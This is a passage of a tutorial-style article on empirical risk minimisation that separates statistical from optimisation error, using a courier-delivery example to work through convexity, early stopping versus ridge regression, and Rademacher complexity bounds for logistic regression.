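# Separating statistical error from optimisation error in empirical risk minimisation

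## The two questions behind empirical risk minimisation

Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) is the standard way to fit a predictive model to data. Someone picks a family of predictors with adjustable numbers, then keeps the setting of those numbers that gives the smallest average error on a set of past examples. Ordinary linear regression and the training of most neural networks both work this way.

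Empirical risk minimisation can fail in two ways. The setting that fits the past examples best may predict new cases poorly, because those examples are only a sample. The computation used to find that setting may also stop early or get stuck. Researchers study the first problem with statistics and the second with optimisation theory. Together, their results give a guarantee about the trained predictor for some models but not for others, including most neural networks, and the reasons differ from model to model.

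### Loss, parameters and risk

Suppose a courier firm wants to predict how many minutes a delivery will take. The input x is the distance in kilometres, the outcome y is the time, and a simple predictor has the form θ₁ + θ₂ × distance. The parameters are θ = (θ₁, θ₂), and d is the number of parameters, here two. A loss function ℓ measures how bad each mistake is. Under the squared loss, predicting 20 minutes for a delivery that took 22 gives a loss of (22 − 20)² = 4.

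Suppose the firm has records of n = 3 deliveries: 2 km in 14 minutes, 5 km in 22 and 8 km in 33. The parameters (8, 3) predict 14, 23 and 32 minutes. The losses are 0, 1 and 1, which average about 0.67. This average loss on the training examples is the empirical risk, F_n(θ). The lowest empirical risk any straight line can achieve is 0.5, with parameters of roughly (7.17, 3.17). So (8, 3) is a near-minimiser, meaning its empirical risk is within a tolerance ρ of the smallest possible value, here with ρ = 0.17.

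The firm cares about deliveries it has not made yet. The population risk F(θ) is the expected loss on a new example from the distribution that generates the data. Nobody can compute F because nobody knows that distribution, so we use F_n in its place. This substitution relies on an assumption, which Berner, Grohs and colleagues (2021) state in its usual form in *The Modern Mathematics of Deep Learning*, that the training examples and the new example are independent draws from one fixed distribution. A firm that trains on summer deliveries and predicts winter ones violates this assumption.

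The symbol θ* denotes the parameters with the smallest population risk in the chosen family. The excess risk of a trained predictor is its population risk minus F(θ*). It arises because the predictor is learned from a sample, using an algorithm that may not minimise the empirical risk exactly.

### M-estimation and the two questions

Statisticians call empirical risk minimisation "M-estimation". The name comes from robust statistics in the 1960s, where the M stood for "maximum likelihood type". The original problem was to estimate a single central value from noisy measurements by minimising a sum of penalties on the errors. Using the squared error as the penalty gives the sample mean, the absolute error gives the median, and minus the logarithm of an assumed probability density gives the maximum likelihood estimate, so one definition covered all three.

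Van der Vaart (2012), in *M–and Z-Estimators*, defines an M-estimator as the maximiser of a criterion function built from the observations. Minimising an average loss is the same as maximising its negative. A Z-estimator (Z for zero) instead solves an equation, typically one obtained by setting a derivative to zero. Van der Vaart also allows estimators that only nearly maximise the criterion, and notes that they often behave like exact maximisers as the sample grows.

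Bach (2025), in *Learning Theory from First Principles*, points out that van der Vaart's theorems on M-estimation cover empirical risk minimisation. They describe precisely where the estimated parameters settle as n goes to infinity, including their limiting normal distribution. Bach notes, however, that one cannot tell from the limit alone how large n must be before this description holds, and that the difficulty grows with d. Learning theory mostly accepts less precise results so that they hold at a given n.

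Bach and Chizat (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Infinitely Wide Neural Networks*, draw two questions from the M-estimation set-up. The first is how well a minimiser, obtained "no matter how", predicts on unseen data. The second is how to obtain an approximate minimiser, regardless of how well it predicts on unseen data. They note that researchers often treat the questions separately, although their own work on very large models often treats them together. Jiao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Error Analysis of Deep Learning*, describe a similar division in research on neural networks. Analyses that start from a class of functions often assume exact minimisation. Those that start from training dynamics follow one specified algorithm, and their statistical guarantees hold only for particular training regimes.

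Working apart is harmless only if the results can be put back together afterwards, and a short calculation shows when they can.

### The separation, line by line

Let θ̂ be the parameters that training returns and θ_n an exact minimiser of the empirical risk. The quantity to control is the excess risk F(θ̂) − F(θ*). Add and subtract the empirical risk at θ̂, at θ_n and at θ*:

F(θ̂) − F(θ*) = [F(θ̂) − F_n(θ̂)] + [F_n(θ̂) − F_n(θ_n)] + [F_n(θ_n) − F_n(θ*)] + [F_n(θ*) − F(θ*)]

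The inserted terms cancel, so this is an identity. Δ denotes the uniform deviation sup|F − F_n|, the largest gap between population and empirical risk over the parameters training can choose from. Each bracketed term has a simple upper bound.

| Bracket | At most | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| F(θ̂) − F_n(θ̂) | Δ | θ̂ lies in the set, and Δ is the largest gap anywhere in it |
| F_n(θ̂) − F_n(θ_n) | ρ | θ̂ is a near-minimiser with tolerance ρ |
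| F_n(θ_n) − F_n(θ*) | 0 | no parameters have lower empirical risk than θ_n |
| F_n(θ*) − F(θ*) | Δ | θ* lies in the set too |

Adding the four bounds gives

F(θ̂) − F(θ*) ≤ 2 sup|F − F_n| + ρ.

The bound separates the statistical error from the optimisation error. The statistical term, 2 sup|F − F_n|, does not depend on how training found θ̂, and the computational term, ρ, depends only on the training data. If the uniform deviation sup|F − F_n| is 0.03 and the optimiser stops within ρ = 0.01 of the minimum, the trained predictor's risk exceeds that of the best in the class by at most 2 × 0.03 + 0.01 = 0.07. A perfect optimiser would lower this bound only to 0.06.

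The supremum bounds brackets that contain only two parameter vectors, θ̂ and θ*. It is unnecessary for θ*, which depends on the distribution and not on the sample. F_n(θ*) is therefore an ordinary average of independent terms and converges to F(θ*) by the law of large numbers. That argument fails for θ̂. As Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin (2021) explain in *Deep learning*, training fits θ̂ to the sample, so its empirical risk is a biased estimate of its population risk.

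An extreme case shows how large the bias can be. If 1,024 people answer ten yes-or-no questions by tossing coins, on average one of them gets all ten right. That person's error rate is 0 on the sample and 0.5 on new questions. A guesser picked in advance would almost certainly have shown a much smaller gap. The gap comes from selection, and a bound that holds for all 1,024 guessers at once accounts for this, whoever turns out to have the best score.

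Bartlett and colleagues call the step crude, but add that in many situations it cannot be improved by more than a constant factor without stronger assumptions. The result is only an upper bound. If losses lie between 0 and 1 and the uniform deviation is 0.5, the right-hand side is at least 1, so the inequality holds for every predictor, and a trained model may still predict very well. The bound is useful only when sup|F − F_n| is small, which requires some limit on the parameters and enough examples. Both can be worked out for logistic regression with bounded weights.

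### Approximation error, and two meanings of optimisation error

The excess risk compares the trained predictor with the best one in the chosen family, and the family may itself be poor. Delivery times depend on traffic as well as distance, so even the ideal straight line in distance makes avoidable mistakes at rush hour. Let F° be the smallest population risk that any predictor at all could achieve. (F° need not be zero, because some of the variation in delivery times is noise.) Then

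F(θ̂) − F° = [F(θ̂) − F(θ*)] + [F(θ*) − F°],

and the last bracket is the approximation error. Together with the statistical and optimisation errors it makes up the usual three-way account of why a trained model falls short. The name invites confusion with approximate minimisation, which is a different matter: approximation error would remain if the firm had infinite data and a perfect optimiser. A richer family of predictors lowers it, but usually raises the uniform deviation, since a larger set offers more chances for some member to look better on the sample than it is. Berner and colleagues take this to its limit: if the family contains every possible function, the approximation error vanishes and the statistical error is out of control.

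The literature is less consistent about optimisation error. In *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, Bottou and Bousquet set the tolerance ρ on the empirical risk but define optimisation error as the gap in population risk, F(θ̂) − F(θ_n), averaged over training samples. Berner et al. and Jiao et al. define it as the gap in empirical risk, F_n(θ̂) − F_n(θ_n).

The empirical gap and the population gap can have opposite signs. Suppose the exact minimiser has an empirical risk of 0.10 and a population risk of 0.13, while an optimiser that stopped early returned parameters with an empirical risk of 0.11 and a population risk of 0.12. The empirical gap is +0.01, but the population gap is −0.01 because stopping early happened to help. The empirical gap can never be negative, and one can study it with the training data alone. The population gap depends on both how well the optimiser searched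 and how well the sample happens to represent the population. Adding and subtracting the empirical risks shows that the population gap is at most the empirical gap plus 2 sup|F − F_n|, so the bound again involves statistical error.

Bottou and Bousquet have a good reason for their choice. They want to measure how a rough search affects predictions, and they find that the effect is comparable in size to ρ for the linear models they study. But separating the two errors requires an optimisation term defined without unseen data, so from here on, optimisation error means the empirical gap. Statistical error means the part of the excess risk that comes from seeing a finite sample, which the derivation bounds by 2 sup|F − F_n|. Some authors, including Jiao and colleagues, use "statistical error" for the uniform deviation itself.

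### Convexity and the search for a minimiser

The derivation assumed that training reaches a near-minimiser. This assumption is safe for a large class of models because of a property of their training objective.

A function G of the parameters is convex if its value at the midpoint of any two parameter vectors a and b is at most the average of its values there:

G((a + b)/2) ≤ ½G(a) + ½G(b).

If G is continuous, repeated halving extends this from the midpoint to the whole segment, so G((1 − t)a + tb) ≤ (1 − t)G(a) + tG(b) for every t between 0 and 1. On a graph, the chord between any two points on the curve never passes below the curve.

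Whether the empirical risk is convex depends on how the parameters enter the predictor. Suppose they enter linearly, so that the prediction is θ·Φ(x) = θ₁Φ₁(x) + … + θ_dΦ_d(x), where the features Φ are fixed functions of the input. In the courier example Φ(x) is (1, distance). Take one training example and two parameter vectors a and b. The prediction at their midpoint is exactly the average of their two predictions. If the loss is convex in the prediction, the loss at an average prediction is at most the average of the losses. In symbols,

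ℓ(y, ½(a + b)·Φ(x)) = ℓ(y, ½a·Φ(x) + ½b·Φ(x)) ≤ ½ℓ(y, a·Φ(x)) + ½ℓ(y, b·Φ(x)).

For the 5 km delivery that took 22 minutes, the parameters (10, 2) predict 20 and (6, 4) predict 26. Their squared losses are 4 and 16, which average 10. The midpoint (8, 3) predicts 23, with a loss of 1, which is below that average. Averaging such inequalities over all n examples shows that F_n is convex in θ, and taking expectations shows the same for F. Adding a convex penalty, such as λ times the squared length of θ, keeps the objective convex.

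The argument uses two assumptions, and one is more restrictive than the other. Bach notes that many regard convexity of the loss in the prediction as a weak assumption, because it still permits arbitrarily complicated predictors. The squared loss satisfies it, and so does the logistic loss that classifiers commonly use. But it excludes the natural loss that counts a classifier's mistakes, which jumps from 0 to 1 and so is not convex. Bartlett and colleagues recall that finding the linear classifier with the fewest training mistakes is NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm handles all cases unless P = NP. Finding such a classifier is easy when some linear classifier makes no mistakes at all. Replacing the count with a convex loss makes the problem tractable even when no classifier in the family is perfect.

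The model has to be linear only in its parameters, so its predictions can be nonlinear in the input. The courier firm could add features for the square of the distance, rush hour and the sine of the time of day. Its predictions would then curve and oscillate as the inputs vary, but every θ would still multiply a fixed feature and the empirical risk would stay convex. Bach and Chizat note that the number of features can even be infinite.

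Conversely, the predictor θ₁θ₂ × distance is a straight line in distance, but its squared loss is not convex because the predictor multiplies its parameters together. For a single delivery of 1 km in 1 minute, the loss is (1 − θ₁θ₂)², which equals 0 at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) but 1 at their midpoint (0, 0). Neural networks also multiply parameters across layers, which makes their loss non-convex too.

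What convexity buys is a link between local and global information. Rearrange the chord inequality to get, for any t between 0 and 1,

G(b) ≥ G(a) + [G(a + t(b − a)) − G(a)]/t.

As t shrinks to zero, the fraction becomes the slope of G at a in the direction of b, and for a differentiable function the result is

G(b) ≥ G(a) + ∇G(a)·(b − a).

The right-hand side is the tangent at a. It lies below the function everywhere, even far from a. If the gradient at a is zero, the tangent is flat and the inequality becomes G(b) ≥ G(a) for every b, so a is a global minimum.

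Boyd and Vandenberghe state in *Convex Optimization* that any locally optimal point of a convex problem is globally optimal, even when the parameters are constrained. To see why, suppose some point b had a lower value than a local minimum a. A convex function lies on or below the chord between any two of its points, so every point after a on the way to b would also have a lower value than a. Some of those points are as close to a as one likes, so a could not be a local minimum. An algorithm that keeps moving downhill therefore cannot get stuck at a local minimum that isn't global. A convex problem can still have many minimisers, which share the same empirical risk but may differ in population risk.

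### What the separation requires

Applying the bound 2 sup|F − F_n| + ρ to a real model requires a statistical guarantee that covers every near-minimiser, meaning every parameter with an empirical risk within ρ of the minimum, because the optimiser may return any of them. A uniform bound over the whole parameter set is sufficient but covers more parameters than necessary. A guarantee for the exact minimiser alone is not enough unless a further argument shows that the other near-minimisers predict about as well.

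The other requirement is a method that reaches a near-minimiser and can show that it has. Showing it sounds circular, because the smallest empirical risk is usually unknown until somebody finds it. For a convex objective the tangent removes the circle. Put θ̂ and θ_n in place of a and b and rearrange:

F_n(θ̂) − F_n(θ_n) ≤ ∇F_n(θ̂)·(θ̂ − θ_n) ≤ (length of the gradient at θ̂) × (distance from θ̂ to θ_n).

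If no two points in the parameter set are more than 10 apart, a gradient of length 0.001 guarantees that ρ is at most 0.01, as in the example above. Anyone with the training data can check this without knowing θ_n. The check does not bound the uniform deviation, 0.03 in the same example, which depends on the parameter set and the number of examples and needs a separate proof.

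## Least squares on fixed features, where both errors can be calculated

For linear regression with the squared loss, one can calculate the statistical error and the optimisation error exactly at every step of training. The separation holds here as an upper bound, but stopping the optimiser before it reaches the minimum can give a better predictor.

### The exact minimiser

Suppose the courier firm has records of n = 100 deliveries and wants to predict how many minutes each one deviates from a typical time. It uses two features. Φ₁ is the distance minus its average, rescaled to have mean square 1. Φ₂ equals 1 if the route crosses a toll bridge and 0 otherwise. Only one of the 100 routes crosses the bridge, and that route has average length, so its Φ₁ is 0.

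We assume that the linear model is correct, so each outcome is y = θ*·Φ(x) + ε, where the noise terms ε are independent with mean zero and variance σ². In the example, θ* = (1, 1) and σ² = 1. We also assume that the inputs are fixed, meaning that the firm will drive the same 100 routes again and wants to predict the new times. Bach describes this "fixed design" as mostly a simplifying assumption because it leaves out prediction on new inputs, but it allows a complete analysis with basic linear algebra.

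Let H be the feature covariance matrix, whose entry (j, k) is the average of Φ_jΦ_k over the n inputs. In the example no route has both features nonzero, so the off-diagonal entries are 0, and the diagonal entries are 1 and 0.01. For other data, rotating the coordinates makes the off-diagonal entries vanish. The rotated axes are the eigenvectors of H, and the diagonal entries λ₁, …, λ_d are its eigenvalues. (With a subscript, λ is an eigenvalue; without one, it is still the regularisation strength.) In these coordinates the excess risk is

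F(θ) − F(θ*) = Σ λ_j (θ_j − θ*_j)².

An eigenvalue is the mean square of a feature. The bridge coefficient affects only one route in a hundred, so the bridge feature's eigenvalue is small and a mistake in the coefficient has little weight.

If every eigenvalue is positive, the exact minimiser of the empirical risk has coordinates

θ_{n,j} = θ*_j + (1/λ_j) × (average of Φ_jε over the sample).

That average has variance σ²λ_j/n, so dividing the average by λ_j gives a variance of σ²/(nλ_j). In the excess risk, this variance is multiplied by λ_j, so each direction contributes σ²/n whatever its eigenvalue. Summing over the d directions gives an expected excess risk of σ²d/n for the exact minimiser.

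The bridge coefficient has variance 1/(100 × 0.01) = 1, because the firm estimates it from a single delivery. The distance coefficient has variance 0.01. Each coefficient contributes 0.01 to the excess risk, for a total of 0.02.

The minimiser fits the sample better than θ* does, by σ²d/n on average, so its expected empirical risk is σ² − σ²d/n, while its expected population risk is σ² + σ²d/n. In the example, these are 0.98 and 1.02.

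With random inputs the formula changes, because the covariance of new inputs no longer cancels against H. Mourtada (2019), in *Exact minimax risk for linear least squares*, proved that when the linear model is correct, no method has a smaller worst-case expected excess risk over all θ* than least squares, whatever the distribution of the inputs.

### Gradient descent, one direction at a time

Gradient descent starts at θ₀ = 0 and repeatedly moves against the gradient with step size η. Run it on ½F_n, which has the same minimiser as F_n and avoids a factor of 2. In direction j the gradient is λ_j(θ_j − θ_{n,j}), so

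θ_{t+1,j} − θ_{n,j} = (1 − ηλ_j)(θ_{t,j} − θ_{n,j}).

Each step multiplies the remaining distance by the same factor. After t steps a fraction r_j = (1 − ηλ_j)^t remains, and θ_{t,j} = (1 − r_j)θ_{n,j}. The error in the coefficient is then

θ_{t,j} − θ*_j = −r_jθ*_j + (1 − r_j)(θ_{n,j} − θ*_j).

The first term is the part of the true coefficient that training has not yet reached. The other is the part of the noise that it has already fitted. Square the error, multiply by λ_j, take expectations and sum over the directions. The cross term vanishes because the noise has mean zero, which leaves

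E[F(θ_t)] − F(θ*) = Σ λ_jθ*_j²(1 − ηλ_j)^(2t) + (σ²/n) Σ (1 − (1 − ηλ_j)^t)².

The first sum is the bias and the second is the variance. If η is at most 1 divided by the largest eigenvalue, the bias never rises during training and the variance never falls. The optimisation error equals Σ λ_jr_j²θ_{n,j}², and its expected value is Σ r_j²(λ_jθ*_j² + σ²/n).

Take η = 1 in the courier example. The distance coefficient reaches its fitted value in one step, since 1 − ηλ₁ = 0. The bridge coefficient covers only 1% of its remaining distance per step. The expected values are:

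| Steps | Optimisation error | Bias | Variance | Excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.03 | 1.01 | 0 | 1.01 |
| 1 | 0.0196 | 0.0098 | 0.0100 | 0.0198 |
| 10 | 0.0164 | 0.0082 | 0.0101 | 0.0183 |
| 69 | 0.0050 | 0.0025 | 0.0125 | 0.0150 |
| 200 | 0.0004 | 0.0002 | 0.0175 | 0.0177 |
| Exact minimiser | 0 | 0 | 0.0200 | 0.0200 |

At step 69 the empirical risk is still 0.005 above its minimum, on average, and the population risk is 0.005 below that of the exact minimiser. Another few hundred steps would improve the fit to the sample but undo most of the reduction in population risk.

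This does not contradict the separation. The bound with the uniform deviation is useless here, because F − F_n contains a term linear in θ and the parameters are unbounded. But the square root of the excess risk is a weighted distance from θ*, so the triangle inequality gives a separated bound directly. For any θ̂ with optimisation error ρ,

F(θ̂) − F(θ*) ≤ (√(F(θ_n) − F(θ*)) + √ρ)² ≤ 2[F(θ_n) − F(θ*)] + 2ρ.

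At step 69 the expected value of the right-hand side is 2 × 0.02 + 2 × 0.005 = 0.05, and the true excess risk is 0.015. The bound is correct, but it keeps shrinking as ρ goes to zero, whereas the excess risk is lowest when ρ is about 0.005.

### Stopping early as regularisation

The gain at step 69 comes entirely from the bridge coefficient. The coefficient's true value is 1, and the firm has one observation of it, with noise of variance 1. Using that observation as the estimate gives an expected squared error of 1. Halving it gives an expected squared error of ½, with ¼ from bias and ¼ from noise. After 69 steps, gradient descent has moved the estimate almost exactly halfway to the observed value.

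In general the best fraction to leave unfitted in direction j is

r_j = (σ²/n) / (λ_jθ*_j² + σ²/n),

which is large where noise dominates the signal. Some early stopping always helps if there is noise and at least one direction is still converging. Near the end of training r_j is small, so leaving it unfitted lowers the variance by about 2(σ²/n)r_j and adds bias only in proportion to r_j².

But the best step to stop at depends on θ*, which is unknown. If the bridge added 10 minutes, stopping at step 69 would give an excess risk of 0.26, far worse than the exact minimiser's 0.02. Stopping at the best step, around 459, would give 0.0199, which is almost no improvement. The result agrees with Mourtada's because any fixed number of steps does arbitrarily badly when θ* is large enough, while the exact minimiser has the same expected excess risk for every θ*.

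The training loss falls throughout, so it can't be used to decide when to stop. In practice people hold out some data and stop when the loss on it begins to rise. The number of steps then depends on how well the model predicts unseen data, although the optimisation question was supposed to be separate from that.

Regularisation means accepting some bias to reduce variance. Its standard explicit form is ridge regression, which adds a penalty λ‖θ‖² to F_n, where ‖θ‖ is the length of the parameter vector, and minimises the sum exactly. Ridge keeps a fraction λ_j/(λ_j + λ) of each fitted coefficient, and gradient descent keeps 1 − (1 − ηλ_j)^t. Both shrink coefficients most in the directions with small eigenvalues.

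Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2018), in *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares*, showed that each gradient descent iterate exactly minimises F_n plus a quadratic penalty. The penalty's weight in direction j is λ_jr_j/(1 − r_j), which is close to 1/(ηt) for eigenvalues far below 1/(ηt) and close to zero for eigenvalues far above it. At step 69 the weight is 0.01 on the bridge coefficient and zero on the distance coefficient.

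Ali and colleagues also compared the risk of ridge with that of gradient descent with infinitesimal steps. At every time t, gradient descent's risk is at most 1.69 times that of ridge with λ = 1/t, with no assumptions on the features. When both methods are tuned optimally and their risks are averaged over θ* drawn with no preferred direction, the ratio lies between 1 and 1.22. In the courier example, ridge has an excess risk of 0.0149 at its best penalty, λ = 0.01, and early stopping has an excess risk of 0.0150.

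These results limit how much worse early stopping can be than ridge, but ridge can be worse by much more. *Risk Comparisons in Linear Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) shows that, with random inputs, a correct linear model and matched regularisation, the excess risk of gradient descent is at most a constant times ridge's. On some problems, however, ridge's excess risk is larger by a factor that grows as a power of n, even with the best λ. The shrinkage formulas suggest why. In a direction with a large eigenvalue, the fraction that gradient descent leaves unfitted falls exponentially with t, while the fraction for ridge falls only in proportion to λ.

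Ridge instead has the advantage of restoring the separation between statistical and optimisation error. With the penalty in the objective, the exact minimiser is the predictor the firm wants, and the optimiser only has to get close to it. With λ = 0.01, the penalty also doubles the curvature in the bridge direction from 0.01 to 0.02, so gradient descent needs about half as many steps there.

Gradient descent can take more computation than an exact solution, even when stopped early. An exact ridge solution takes on the order of nd · min(n, d) operations, according to *Implicit vs. explicit regularization for high-dimensional gradient descent* (2025), so gradient descent takes less computation when it stops in fewer than min(n, d) steps. The example has only two parameters, so its 69 steps take more computation than the exact solution, and the benefit of stopping is purely statistical.

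### An inequality for convex smooth objectives

The formulas above rely on the squared loss. Paik, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Basic Inequalities for First-Order Optimization Algorithms with Applications to Statistical Risk Analysis*, connect early stopping to ridge for a much wider class. They assume that the objective F_n is convex and L-smooth, meaning that its gradient changes by at most L times the distance moved. (F_n now stands for whatever objective gradient descent runs on, so for least squares it includes the factor ½.) If gradient descent starts at zero with η ≤ 1/L, then for every reference point z

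F_n(θ_T) − F_n(z) ≤ (‖z‖² − ‖θ_T − z‖²)/(2ηT).

The proof tracks the distance to z. Expanding the square after one step gives

‖θ_t − z‖² − ‖θ_{t+1} − z‖² = 2η∇F_n(θ_t)·(θ_t − z) − η²‖∇F_n(θ_t)‖².

By convexity the tangent lies below the function, so ∇F_n(θ_t)·(θ_t − z) ≥ F_n(θ_t) − F_n(z). The right-hand side is therefore at least

2η[F_n(θ_t) − (η/2)‖∇F_n(θ_t)‖² − F_n(z)].

Smoothness limits how far the function can rise above its tangent: at a distance s the excess is at most Ls²/2. A gradient step has length η‖∇F_n(θ_t)‖, so

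F_n(θ_{t+1}) ≤ F_n(θ_t) − η‖∇F_n(θ_t)‖² + (Lη²/2)‖∇F_n(θ_t)‖² ≤ F_n(θ_t) − (η/2)‖∇F_n(θ_t)‖²,

where the last inequality uses η ≤ 1/L. The objective never rises, so F_n(θ_T) is no larger than any of these values, and

2η[F_n(θ_T) − F_n(z)] ≤ ‖θ_t − z‖² − ‖θ_{t+1} − z‖².

When we sum this over t = 0, …, T − 1, the intermediate distances cancel, leaving ‖z‖² − ‖θ_T − z‖² on the right. Dividing by 2ηT completes the proof.

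Setting z to a minimiser θ_n and dropping the negative term gives a textbook optimisation guarantee, ρ ≤ ‖θ_n‖²/(2ηT). Paik and colleagues get more by leaving z free and keeping the negative term. Since 2z·θ_T ≤ 2‖z‖² + ½‖θ_T‖², the numerator ‖z‖² − ‖θ_T − z‖² is at most 2‖z‖² − ½‖θ_T‖². With λ_T = 1/(ηT) this gives, for every z,

F_n(θ_T) + (λ_T/4)‖θ_T‖² ≤ F_n(z) + λ_T‖z‖².

So the iterate's penalised loss at strength λ_T/4 is no higher than the minimum penalised loss at strength λ_T. The quantity 1/(ηT) acts like a penalty strength, even though the objective has no explicit penalty, and it decreases as training continues.

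The negative term also absorbs noise. For linear, logistic and Poisson regression with fixed inputs, F(θ) equals F_n(θ) + g·θ up to a constant, where g is the average of Φ(x)ε and ε is an outcome minus its mean. Adding g·(θ_T − z) to both sides of the inequality turns it into a statement about population risk. The added term is at most (ηT/2)‖g‖² + ‖θ_T − z‖²/(2ηT), whose last part cancels, so

F(θ_T) − F(z) ≤ (ηT/2)‖g‖² + ‖z‖²/(2ηT).

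More steps increase the noise term and shrink the other term. With the best number of steps T, the excess risk relative to all parameters of length at most b is, with high probability, of order bσ√(d/n) for typical features, up to logarithmic factors. A similar argument gives ridge regression a bound twice as large. Neither bound requires the model to be correct. For Poisson regression, however, gradient descent must project its iterates back into a ball of radius b.

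The bound's generality makes it less precise. In the courier example it is smallest at 14 steps, where it guarantees an expected excess risk of at most about 0.28 on the ordinary squared loss, while the true value is 0.018. Paik and colleagues suggest that assuming strong convexity might recover the faster d/n rate. The slower bound is more useful when d is large, because the expected value of ‖g‖² is σ²/n times the average squared length of the feature vectors. The number of parameters does not appear explicitly, so the bound can be informative even when d exceeds n.

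Paik and colleagues ran all three kinds of regression on simulated data, using either 200 examples and 20 parameters or 100 examples and 200 parameters. They compared the gradient descent path with 500 ridge solutions. The closest match usually had a ridge strength of 1/(4τ), where τ is the sum of the step sizes, and the two methods' lowest risks were close in every case. They chose noise levels that would make risk first fall and then rise, so the experiments show how similar the methods are but not how often early stopping helps. They also drew all features independently with equal variance, so the experiments exclude the steeply decaying eigenvalues found in problems where ridge is known to fall behind.

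## Logistic regression with bounded weights, where the separation works

Least squares has exact formulas for its errors, but most models have only upper bounds. These bounds are easiest to combine for logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes. When the weights are bounded, a single inequality bounds the population risk of every parameter vector simultaneously, and convex optimisation can find a verifiable near-minimiser. Bartlett and colleagues call this combination of uniform convergence and a convex, linearly parametrised objective the classical approach to prediction.

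### The model and its loss

Suppose the courier firm wants to predict whether a delivery will be late. The outcome y is 1 if it is late and −1 if it is on time. The model computes a score u = θ·Φ(x) and converts it into a probability of lateness, 1/(1 + e^(−u)). A score of 0 means 50%, and a score of 2 means 88%. The logistic loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what actually happened:

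ℓ(y, u) = log(1 + e^(−yu)).

With a score of 2, the loss is 0.13 if the delivery is late and 2.13 if it is on time. The parameters θ = 0 give every delivery a 50% chance of being late, so the loss is log 2, about 0.69, either way. A guarantee that the excess risk is at most log 2 is useless, because θ = 0 satisfies it without any data.

The statistical bound depends on three constants, r, B and G. The feature vector Φ(x) has length at most r, and the parameter vector has length at most B. The loss has Lipschitz constant G, meaning that it changes by at most G times the change in the score. For the logistic loss, G = 1, because the size of its slope is the probability the model gave to the outcome that did not happen, which is at most 1.

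The running example has r = 1, B = 10 and n = 10⁶ deliveries. Scores then lie between −10 and 10, so the model can still give probabilities as extreme as 0.00005 and 0.99995.

### From unseen data to coin tosses

In the decomposition of the excess risk, the term F_n(θ*) − F(θ*) has expectation zero because θ* does not depend on the sample. What remains is the optimisation error ρ and the amount by which the empirical risk of θ̂ falls short of its population risk. It is therefore enough to bound the one-sided uniform deviation

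Δ₊ = sup [F(θ) − F_n(θ)], over all θ with ‖θ‖ ≤ B,

and the expected excess risk is then at most E[Δ₊] + ρ.

The difficulty is that F involves data nobody has seen. Imagine a second sample of n examples from the same distribution, with empirical risk F_n′. Averaged over all possible second samples, F_n′(θ) equals F(θ). The supremum of an average is at most the average of the suprema, so

E[Δ₊] ≤ E sup [F_n′(θ) − F_n(θ)] = E sup (1/n) Σ [ℓ_i′(θ) − ℓ_i(θ)],

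where ℓ_i(θ) is the loss on example i of the real sample and ℓ_i′(θ) is the loss on example i of the imagined one. Swapping these two examples flips the sign of their difference, but it leaves the expectation unchanged because both come from the same distribution. So we can toss a fair coin for each i and multiply the difference by the resulting sign, s_i = 1 or −1. Bounding the supremum of the difference by two separate suprema gives

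E[Δ₊] ≤ 2 E sup (1/n) Σ s_iℓ_i(θ).

Statisticians call this step symmetrisation. The expectation on the right, without the factor 2, is the Rademacher complexity of the losses. It measures how well the class can match noise. A class with only one θ has complexity zero, since the signs average out. The complexity is large if, for most sequences of tosses, some θ has high losses on the examples that came up heads and low losses on the rest.

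### Removing the loss, then the supremum

The contraction lemma replaces each loss by G times the score u_i(θ) = θ·Φ(x_i) and shows that the expected supremum does not fall. Its proof handles one example at a time. Fix every sign except the last, and let b(θ) be the sum of the other terms. Averaging over the last sign gives

½ sup [b(θ) + ℓ_n(θ)] + ½ sup [b(θ′) − ℓ_n(θ′)] = ½ sup [b(θ) + b(θ′) + ℓ_n(θ) − ℓ_n(θ′)],

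where the supremum on the right runs over both θ and θ′. The difference between the two losses is at most G|u_n(θ) − u_n(θ′)|. The rest of the expression stays the same if θ and θ′ trade places, so we can label them so that u_n(θ) is the larger score and drop the absolute value. Splitting the supremum again gives the original expression with Gu_n in place of ℓ_n. Repeating this for the other examples removes the loss function entirely.

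What remains is linear in θ, and this makes the supremum easy to calculate:

E sup (1/n) Σ s_i θ·Φ(x_i) = (B/n) E‖Σ s_iΦ(x_i)‖,

because the best θ of length B points in the same direction as the sum. That sum is a random walk of n steps, each of length at most r and each forwards or backwards at random. In its squared length the cross terms s_is_jΦ(x_i)·Φ(x_j) average to zero, which leaves at most nr². The expected distance from the start is therefore at most r√n, and

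E[Δ₊] ≤ 2GBr/√n.

In the example this is 2 × 10/1,000 = 0.02. With 100 deliveries it would be 2, which is useless. Srebro's *Learning and Optimization* gives the same bound, 2Br/√n, for the exact minimiser of the hinge loss max(0, 1 − yu). Support vector machines use this loss, which also has G = 1.

The bound does not depend on the number of parameters d. Similarly, a random walk of a million unit steps typically ends within about a thousand units of its start, whether it moves in two dimensions or ten million. A cruder proof would cover the ball with a fine grid and apply the law of large numbers at each grid point. The number of grid points grows exponentially with d, so that proof gives a bound of order √((d/n) log n), which exceeds 1 here once d reaches the sample size n.

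The dimension can still matter through r and B. If the firm adds features without rescaling them, the feature vectors get longer. With 10,000 features that each equal 1 or −1, r = 100 and the bound rises from 0.02 to 2. Dividing those features by 100 would restore r = 1, but the same predictions would then need weights 100 times as large.

The bound covers every θ in the ball at once, so it holds however the firm found its parameters, even if it stopped an optimiser early or tried thousands of settings and kept the best on the training data. With an extra term, the bound also holds with high probability, not just on average. For any θ in the ball, the losses differ by at most 10, so replacing one training example changes Δ₊ by at most 10/n. McDiarmid's inequality limits how far such a quantity can be from its mean. Here it implies that Δ₊ exceeds its mean by more than 10√(log(1/δ)/(2n)) with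 probability at most δ. For δ = 0.01 the extra term is 0.015, so with probability at least 99%, no θ in the ball has a population risk more than about 0.035 above its empirical risk.

Nothing so far has required the loss to be convex. Consider the loss 1/(1 + e^(yu)), which is the probability the model gave to the wrong outcome. It is not convex in the score, but its slope never exceeds ¼, so its bound is even smaller, 0.005. However, an optimiser may not find a near-minimiser for this loss.

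### A penalty instead of a limit

Software for logistic regression usually adds a penalty instead of imposing a limit on ‖θ‖. It minimises

P_n(θ) = F_n(θ) + (λ/2)‖θ‖²

over all θ. (The factor ½ makes the added curvature exactly λ, so this λ is twice the one in the ridge formulas for least squares.) Let P(θ) = F(θ) + (λ/2)‖θ‖² be the population version and θ_λ its minimiser.

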